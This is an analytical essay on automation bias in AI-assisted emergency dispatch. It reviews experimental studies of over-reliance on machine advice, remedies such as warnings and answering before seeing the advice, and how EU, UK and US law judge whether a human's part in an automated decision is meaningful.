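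In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct evaluation. Time pressure made these reversals more severe but not more frequent.

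In dispatch, a slightly wrong priority might delay an ambulance by a few minutes, while a badly wrong one might leave a stroke patient waiting an hour. If hurrying makes errors larger but no more frequent, a centre that only counts errors would see no difference between busy and quiet hours.

The 7% is also far below the prescribing students' error rates. The tasks and the ways of counting differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that the pathologists, like the Copenhagen dispatchers, had formed their own views before they saw the advice.

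Experience with a system that is always right may reduce checking more than a deadline does. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, so these figures overstate the bias, but ten correct suggestions seem to have been enough to make even experts vulnerable to it.

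Automation bias persists with newer AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, also from 2026, cites a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Fluent, confident prose might well make wrong advice more persuasive than a bare score would, but *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the experiments it covers did not test. These results also don't show whether automation bias grows with workload.

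Better software could make dispatchers less likely to catch each error and still be safer overall. Suppose an old program is wrong 10% of the time and dispatchers catch 60% of its errors, so four wrong recommendations in every 100 get through. A new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but dispatchers have come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors, so 1.6 in every 100 get through. Patients are better off, even though humans are much less likely to catch the machine's mistakes.

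### Is it a bias or a sensible economy?

Some of what looks like automation bias on a busy shift may be a reasonable use of time. Let *e* be the machine error rate (the share of recommendations that are wrong), *d* the chance that a check exposes an error, and *B* the harm avoided by correcting one. If a check takes *t* seconds and each second of delay does harm *w* to the people waiting, checking is worthwhile when

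$$e \, d \, B > t \, w.$$

Suppose the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check exposes half the errors, and each check takes 20 seconds. The dispatcher then has to make 100 checks, on average, to catch one error, which takes about 33 minutes. Those checks delay nobody on a quiet night, but if three callers are always waiting, they add 100 minutes of total waiting time. The best policy is therefore to check less when the queue is long, and a dispatcher who does so isn't necessarily biased.

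But this only justifies skipping routine checks. If a caller mentions that her father can't lift his left arm and the software has proposed a low priority, the chance that the proposal is wrong rises from 2% to, say, 30%. At that rate, catching an error takes about seven checks, or a little over two minutes, which is easy to justify even with people waiting. It therefore makes sense for dispatchers to ignore the details of most recommendations while staying alert for signs of trouble. But noticing those signs takes attention, which busy dispatchers are short of.

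The prescribing experiment shows how much the verdict depends on the machine's error rate. Per 100 cases, students made about 57 errors with the alerts off, 14 when the alerts were right and 142 when they were wrong (each case offered two ways to make a mistake). If *q* is the share of cases in which the system is wrong, students make fewer errors with it than without it as long as

$$14(1-q) + 142q < 57, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

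The system was actually wrong in half of the cases where it was on, so the students would have done better without it. But the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate and only occasionally incorrect. If the system had been wrong 5% of the time, students who behaved in exactly the same way would have made about 20 errors per 100 cases instead of 57. (This counts both kinds of error as equally bad, and assumes that every patient's list includes a dangerous drug, which real lists mostly don't.)

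Still, the researchers had also told the students to double-check every alert against the reference, and no other patients were waiting. Saving time and effort is a weaker excuse for skipping an easy check in those conditions than it is for a dispatcher with a queue.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias partly by what the person knew. In the weak form, someone follows the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, which suggests negligence. In the strong form, she is aware of that evidence and follows the machine anyway, which suggests that she has deferred to the machine's authority. They would not necessarily apply either label to an error caused by an unreasonable workload.

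That seems fair to the dispatcher, but the promise that she has the final say still isn't kept. The stroke patient waits just as long whether the dispatcher was biased, careless or overwhelmed. A centre can reasonably defend staff who accept most proposals unchecked on a very busy night, but it can't also claim that they were catching the software's errors.

### From the laboratory to the dispatch room

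The prescribing students were 24 years old on average, most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and they received two movie vouchers for taking part. Experienced dispatchers might do better, but evidence from other professions gives only limited support for this. Experience helped the radiologists, but not enough to protect them from automation bias. In a simulated engine fire that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the healthy engine, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In a later study by the same research group, experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

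Simulation could distort the results in either direction. Participants may take less care when no patient can die, or more care because they know that researchers are watching. Experiments also contain far more machine errors than any service would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to measure how often participants catch them. If people check less when errors are rare, dispatchers using good software might catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did in the laboratory.

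Laboratory time pressure is also artificial. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, for example, gave participants in a luggage-screening task either 5 or 10 seconds for each X-ray image. A dispatcher has no such fixed limit and can spend longer on one call by making other callers wait. Dispatchers can also work without the software. In the Ben-Gurion study, they did this more as events became more complex, the opposite of what a simple workload theory predicts.

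The finding most likely to carry over to dispatchers is that people check less when a machine has already given them an answer. It appeared in a single task, among people whom the researchers had explicitly warned about errors. The specific error rates and the lack of any effect from complexity are unlikely to carry over, because checking works so differently in a dispatch room. The students could open a reliable, unchanging reference whenever they liked. A dispatcher often has to get her evidence by asking a frightened caller another question, and she may not be able to do that once the caller hangs up.

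## What does a dispatcher need in order to overrule the machine?

To overrule the software well, a dispatcher needs evidence that doesn't come from it, and the time and skill to judge that evidence. She also needs permission to disagree and a better alternative. An override button provides none of these. Researchers have tried to make people better at overruling machines through warnings, training and explanations, mostly with disappointing results. Changing the timing or wording of the advice has worked better, but it can also lead people to ignore good advice.

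### Power, judgement and catching errors

The promise that a dispatcher has final authority implies that she can overrule the software, that she judges each call herself, and that she catches the software's errors. Each of these can be true without the next. In the case of the father who has fallen and can't lift his left arm, the software gives the call a low priority. A dispatcher with a working override button may approve that priority the moment it appears, because the last 200 were fine. She could have overruled it, but she hasn't judged the call herself. Another dispatcher reads the notes, decides that a fall without bleeding can wait, and approves the same priority. She has judged the call herself, but she misses the stroke because she never asked whether he could move his arms.

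If the machine classes a stroke as a low-priority fall, a dispatcher who raises every fall to high priority out of habit will correct the error without having judged the call. Another dispatcher may recognise the stroke at once but be unable to act on it, if changing a priority takes a supervisor's code and the supervisor is busy with a motorway crash.

A dispatcher who overrules the computer badly still has authority over the decision. If she distrusts the computer and sends a crew from across town instead of the nearer one it recommended, the patient waits longer than if she had accepted the recommendation. The operator's promise of human control is still true, because she made the decision.

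An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people with the authority to overrule an AI may not do so accurately. Participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time and overrode 30.5% of it, so as a group they were hardly rubber-stamping. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the correct advice. Since correct advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They were right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

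To overrule the machine when it is wrong, a dispatcher needs an ability researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how to measure it, uses a definition that requires both telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A dispatcher can therefore let an error through because she didn't notice it, or because she noticed it but changing it was too much trouble.

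### What it takes on a shift

Without independent evidence, a dispatcher can only guess whether to trust a recommendation. Suppose the vehicle-tracking feed froze ten minutes ago. The map and the software will both place ambulance 12 outside the hospital, and she will approve sending it even though the crew is now across the river. She can't find the error by studying the screen more carefully, but she could if she heard the crew give their location over the radio.

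Bad evidence can also produce bad overrides. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred the level from an auxiliary tank that stayed full, concluded that too much water was flowing, and shut off the backup pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the core melted, even though the operators had the power to overrule the machine and judged the situation for themselves.

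A shortage of time is easier to see, because dispatchers who are short of time approve proposals within a second or two. Long queues can cause it, and so can the design of the software. If the software sends the proposed ambulance automatically unless the dispatcher objects within ten seconds, she can still overrule it, but she has no time for any check that takes longer than that.

Skill fades when a machine does most of the work. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he pulled back again. Four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in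 Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and that loss of skill is one suggested cause of the crash.

In a dispatch room, the loss of skill may go unnoticed until the system goes down. Before then, a dispatcher might think a call's low priority is wrong but leave it, because she has so rarely ranked calls herself that she can't say what the priority should be.

A dispatcher who is allowed to overrule the machine can still be penalized for doing so. Suppose she has to explain herself to her supervisor when she upgrades a call and the crew finds a man with a hangover, but not when she accepts a wrong proposal. After a few such conversations, she will override only when she is certain, even though a second opinion would be useful in many less certain cases. Formal rules can have the same effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022)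 reports that Allegheny County's child-welfare service requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such rules may prevent careless overrides, but they require paperwork only when a worker disagrees with the algorithm.

A dispatcher may also know that a proposal is wrong but have nothing to replace it with. Suppose the software proposes ambulance 12 for a patient who can't breathe, but the crew has radioed that it is nearly out of oxygen, and the screen shows no other free vehicle. Asking the neighbouring county for help means a phone call and perhaps a five-minute wait. The dispatcher approves ambulance 12, and the record shows that she agreed with the software. Copenhagen's all-or-nothing protocol for cardiac-arrest alerts created a milder version of this problem.

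### Warnings, training and accountability

The cheapest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested several versions of this with 144 students, who flew a simulator alone or in pairs. An automated aid gave each crew six wrong instructions. Each time, the gauges or the map showed that the aid was wrong, and the students knew that these were always accurate. Students whose training said that they could check the aid followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Telling students that they must check it had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. A second crew member didn't help either. (The second student had multiplication problems to work through, much as a colleague in a dispatch room has calls of her own.)

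Training that explained automation bias and how to prevent it reduced the average to 2.59. But these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The training had no effect on omission errors.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested a warning in personnel selection. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to another screen. One group read a warning that similar systems make errors. Another read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer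 questions about their reasoning.

The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in a control group. But the warned group did not pick significantly more of the right applicants. It averaged 4.39 out of five in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 and 4.46. The task was easy and left little room for improvement, so a harder one might have shown a benefit. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did, which is a problem for any dispatch centre that relies on staff to assess their own oversight of the software. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices.

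Experiencing failures may affect people more than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite several process-control experiments, including one by Bahner and colleagues from 2008, in which a system failed during training and the trainees later checked it more. A dispatch centre could do something similar by having trainees work through old calls that the software got wrong. But relying less on a machine helps only if people do it selectively, and a trainee who has just seen five failures in a row may conclude that failures are common.

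The results on accountability conflict. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people in a flight simulation checked more and made significantly better decisions when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who felt accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

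When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. The pilots' own sense of accountability did seem to matter, but a manager can't simply order people to feel that. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. To apply this to a dispatcher, a supervisor would review what she asked and checked on a sample of calls. If the centre judges her mainly on speed, she has a reason to approve the machine's recommendations faster.

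### Changing the advice

Explanations often make wrong advice more convincing, though they ought to help people judge it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes research in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with source citations or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

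Explanations seem to help when they make the machine's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A list of the caller's words that led to a low priority might be easy enough to check, since the dispatcher can compare it with what she heard, but a paragraph of medical reasoning probably wouldn't be.

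Other additions to the screen have done little better. The *Hallucinations* review describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI advice. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two best answers to 122 low-confidence questions. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Having people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer avoided this imbalance. But on the questions the AI had right, they scored 25 points lower than those who saw its two best answers.

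Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's answer has worked better. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. The system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In this experiment and a second one, people judged less accurately when they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own. The paper also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals. People who answered first did better when the AI was wrong, but still showed some automation bias.

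Interventions designed to force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. A dispatcher with calls waiting may try to bypass them. People who answer before seeing the machine's recommendation may also stick to their answer when the machine is right. Agudo's paper describes a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's estimate, and changed their predictions in only a minority of cases.

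In dispatch, this method would work better for setting call priorities than for cardiac-arrest alerts. The call-taker has to choose a priority anyway, so the software could hold back its own until she has entered hers, which would add a few seconds. Holding back an arrest alert until she has made up her mind could delay chest compressions.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to dispatch, which varied the wording of the advice. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight written summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at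 random, and trained a language model to recommend the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw the model's output as a recommendation to call the police, and others saw it as a flag for risk of violence.

Participants without AI advice showed no significant racial or religious bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose summaries didn't mention religion. Non-experts showed similar disparities. When the same model's output appeared as a flag instead of a recommendation, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

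A recommendation from the biased model nearly tripled clinicians' odds of calling the police, whereas a flag from it had no detectable effect. This is encouraging, but the flags may have prevented bias simply because people ignored them. Flags from an unbiased model still influenced clinicians somewhat, but not non-experts. A centre that changes "send police" to "possible violence" should therefore expect dispatchers to follow less of the model's bad advice, and probably less of its good advice too.

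### Is human oversight a false comfort?

Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard, because people can't do the oversight expected of them. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require human discretion, and a few require "meaningful" human involvement, though the legal meaning of that term is disputed.

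Green cites evidence that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides often make decisions worse. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and detain them instead. Police in London made the opposite mistake with a facial recognition system, judging its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. He also sees a problem in the task itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

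From this he concludes that oversight policies do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe enough to use. He argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when staff regularly override it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that their staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. They would then have to seek public approval. A dispatch centre would have to test its own dispatchers with the software before using it on live calls.

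However, much of Green's evidence concerns predictions of what a defendant will do months later. A judge has little relevant information that the algorithm lacks, and if he detains someone, he never learns whether release would have been safe. A dispatcher can hear a man gasping or know that a bridge is closed, and a crew can tell her within the hour what it found. Her overrides should be better than a judge's when she has information that the software lacks. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But when a dispatcher has only the same map as the software, his argument fully applies to her.

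People can also benefit from a tool they oversee badly. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Yet across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and those without it to 83.68. Such a tool may be worth adopting, but its safety doesn't come from human oversight.

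Copenhagen's dispatchers missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests, so waiting for proof could also lead to deaths if it delays a tool that helps. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he doubts that it could fully solve the problem. He mentions having people decide first, and offering them support rather than specific recommendations. Adam and colleagues did roughly the latter with their flags. These are good reasons to keep testing particular tools in particular dispatch rooms. But a person's approval of a tool's output doesn't justify assuming that the tool is safe, and Green is right that the operator should have to show that it is.

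### Blame without control

The promise of human control also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

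After Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error in headlines, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Coverage of Flight 447 concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and call that person the "final authority". Elish objects that the pilot still bears the responsibility even though automation now shares control.

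Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish draws on a few famous accidents, and she studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Elish expects people to blame the operator most readily right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the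 machine.

A death after a late ambulance could easily fit that description. Suppose the log shows that a dispatcher approved a low priority at 03:12, and the patient died at 03:40. The log includes her name, but it may not show the four calls she had waiting, and it doesn't show that a supervisor told her last week to stop upgrading falls. Holding her accountable could make her check more carefully next time if she has the time to check and permission to act on what she finds. Otherwise, her employer can discipline her, but the next wrong priority is just as likely to get through.

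## What does the law count as human involvement?

European and British law both require a person's part in an automated decision to be real, but neither sets an override rate or any other number that would prove it. Courts and regulators have mostly asked what the person knew, what she did and what she had the power to change. In the United States, almost no binding rules require 911 dispatchers to review the software's advice.

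### Dispatch software under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to set priorities in dispatching them. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are included because they make decisions "in very critical situations for the life and health of persons".

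A tool stays on the list even when a human is in charge. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of official examples, includes an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency during a call and helps the call-taker classify it. That fairly describes Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest program. The Commission also counts a tool that flags urgent calls in the queue, even though the call-taker decides how to handle them.

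Transcription falls outside point 5(d), even when the software picks out keywords, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. For benefits offices, the Commission also exempts software that summarises a conversation, provided the caseworker was present and can check the summary. It gives no example for emergency calls, but if the same reasoning applied there, software that left a patient's slurred speech out of its summary could fall outside the oversight rules. A traditional question protocol is probably outside the Act because people wrote its rules. All of this is the Commission's reading, and its fuller guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in May 2026.

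In the amended text published by the European Commission, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider (usually the software company) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

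Article 14 clearly covers the power to overrule, which is the first part of the promise of final authority, but it is vaguer about independent judgement and catching errors. A provider might try to meet the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual, although a similar instruction made no difference in Skitka's simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice alone would not be enough, because the article requires effective oversight and a provider therefore has to find out whether its measures work. That seems the better reading, but no court has had to decide because the duty does not apply yet.

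Providers control only some of the causes of automation bias. The dispatch centre decides how many people work a shift, how it trains them and whether a supervisor scolds them for upgrading calls. Article 26 requires the centre to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read it together with Article 14, so that a centre would have to deal with the causes it controls.

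They also see a risk of too many overrides. Article 14 warns against over-reliance but does not mention algorithm aversion, so a cautious provider might design its software to encourage overrides. Its customers' override rates would then look reassuring, even though some patients got a worse response than the software had recommended.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely shows automation bias, and that re-running a centre's decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could review the working conditions and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps. The Act's separate logging duties would supply some of that evidence. A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Article 14 sets no override rate, catch rate or minimum checking time. Its one concrete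 rule requires two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, but this doesn't extend to dispatch.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because the exemption applies to the model rather than the individual copy, a public dispatch centre could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still have until August 2030. For now, the centre's main duty to its own staff under the AI Act is to support their "AI literacy", and the same regulation clarified that the centre need not guarantee any particular level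 of it.

### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation can also stay outside the article by having a human decide, so whether the article applies depends largely on how much the human has to do.

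The European Court of Justice dealt with part of that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score and got only general information. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, it reasoned, the lender could say that a person had decided and the agency could say that it had decided nothing, so the applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation. The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people are protected without having to object first.

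The court relied on something close to an override rate to conclude that lenders drew strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so a low override rate counted as evidence against human involvement. But the judges set no threshold, and they did not ask whether the bank's staff had agreed with the scores after careful thought. They looked only at poor scores, which is sensible because a bank that approved every good score and reconsidered every bad one could have a low overall override rate and still decide the cases that hurt people.

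For a dispatch centre, the equivalent would be how often dispatchers raise a low priority. A court would learn little about that from overrides that swap one nearby ambulance for another.

### Is a dispatch priority such a decision?

A dispatch priority can probably fall under Article 22, although no European court seems to have ruled on it. The priority concerns an identifiable patient, whose address and symptoms are in the record. If the software classes a stroke as a minor fall, the patient may wait an hour for treatment that works best early, which is surely as significant as being refused a loan. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so whether it applies also depends on what the dispatcher does.

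If the software sets the priority and nobody looks at it, the article applies on its ordinary wording. If a dispatcher approves it in a second without reading the notes, a court could well reach the same result. SCHUFA strengthens that argument but doesn't settle it. In that case, one company produced the score and another acted on it, which created the gap. A dispatch centre usually runs the software and makes the decision itself, so the patient knows whom to ask. A court could limit the "draws strongly" test to cases where one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, and consider only whether the dispatcher's review was genuine when a dispatch centre does both.

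Vehicle choice is a weaker candidate. A program that proposes the nearest free ambulance evaluates almost nothing about the patient. The UK regulator's guidance similarly distinguishes a system that evaluates personal information from one that applies a simple rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A statistical risk score would be the first kind of system, and a nearest-ambulance rule would be the second.

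Even where Article 22 applies, a national law could authorise automated dispatch, with safeguards. For decisions that use health data, as nearly all medical dispatch does, the GDPR also requires either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. An unconscious patient can't give consent. One of the usual safeguards, the right to have a human reconsider the decision, helps little unless the review happens in time to prevent a delay. Where police handle calls as part of fighting crime, a separate EU directive with a similar rule applies instead of the GDPR.

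### Two signatures in the Uber case

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at an actual human review in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said the decisions weren't automated, because members of a specialist risk team had examined each case and two of them had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

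The appeal court, however, found that the human involvement amounted to little more than a symbolic act. Uber lost the point because it described a procedure without enough evidence of how it was carried out. It hadn't shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers and heard their side before the decision, or explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The drivers did not have to prove that the team was rubber-stamping decisions.

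A dispatch centre's log of approvals shows only who clicked a button, so it would be no better evidence of human involvement than Uber's rule that two people had to agree. The court did not name an override rate that would have satisfied it. Its reasoning suggests it would have wanted case notes, training records and some sign that the reviewers had information of their own.

Emergency call-takers have one advantage over Uber's team, because they routinely hear from the person affected by the decision. But the colleague who assigns the ambulance may never hear the call. A centre that wanted to count her approval as the human decision would need to show what other information she had. Fines have also become large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

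### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new articles also define a solely automated decision more plainly, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement".

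Section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018 now applies the same test to police and other law-enforcement processing, which may include some of what a police control room does. Under section 50A, a decision is significant only if it affects the person adversely. Sending a patrol car late to a burglary victim might qualify, but the wording more naturally fits a decision to stop or arrest someone.

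Ambulance services benefit less from the relaxed rules than most organisations do. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including health data, so a service that let software alone set medical priorities would generally need legal authority and a substantial public interest. Ambulance services therefore have a strong reason to say that their dispatchers are meaningfully involved.

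The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained what that takes in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can change the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
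- take into account the relevant data behind the decision

The list isn't exhaustive, and the ICO expects the person to meet it for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough. If a supervisor reviews one call in 50 the next morning, she may improve the service, but the other 49 decisions still had no human involvement. Software that sends an ambulance unless the dispatcher objects within ten seconds would probably fail too, since the dispatcher's silence doesn't show that she reviewed anything.

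This is stricter than a sensible dispatcher would be on a very busy night, when she may have to skip some checks so other callers don't wait. The draft guidance doesn't make that trade-off unlawful in itself, but it implies that the unchecked proposals are automated decisions. A centre in that position would do better to find a legal basis for automating routine calls than to describe them all as human decisions.

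The ICO applies the same reasoning to hiring in *Meaningful human involvement*. In one example, software grades job applicants and a manager approves the rejection of everyone marked red. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated despite the manager's approval, and notes that other applicants in the same process may get a proper human assessment. Dispatchers could easily produce the same split by studying the calls that the software marks urgent and accepting the ones it marks minor without checking them. Their override rate would be an average of the two groups, and the patients in danger of being missed are among the calls marked minor.

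No British rule sets how often a reviewer should disagree with a system. The closest equivalent is older ICO advice. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output. Because both conditions had to be met, a high rate of agreement is a reason to look more closely, but a reviewer can answer it by showing her reasoning.

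The ICO asks for more evidence in its audit toolkit. *Human review* tells organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, keep reviewers' caseloads manageable and set their own target accuracy rate for their tests. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to find out whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. This comes closer to testing whether people catch errors than anything in the AI Act.

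The details may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the ICO's consultation on its draft closed on 29 May 2026, with final guidance planned for that summer. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September and must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027.

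### American 911 centres

Cities and counties run most American 911 centres, and no federal statute appears to require their dispatchers to review an AI's recommendation. The Federal Communications Commission regulates how phone companies deliver 911 calls and callers' locations, but not how a centre ranks the calls. States set their own rules for 911 services, which vary a good deal and often cover training for call-takers.

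Civil-rights law bars dispatch centres that receive federal money from discriminating by race, and it requires public services to accommodate people with disabilities. A tool that sent police more often to Black callers in a mental health crisis, as the biased model in Adam's experiment recommended, could therefore cause legal trouble whether or not a dispatcher approved each decision. But these laws concern how centres treat the public, so they provide no test of whether the dispatcher used her own judgement.

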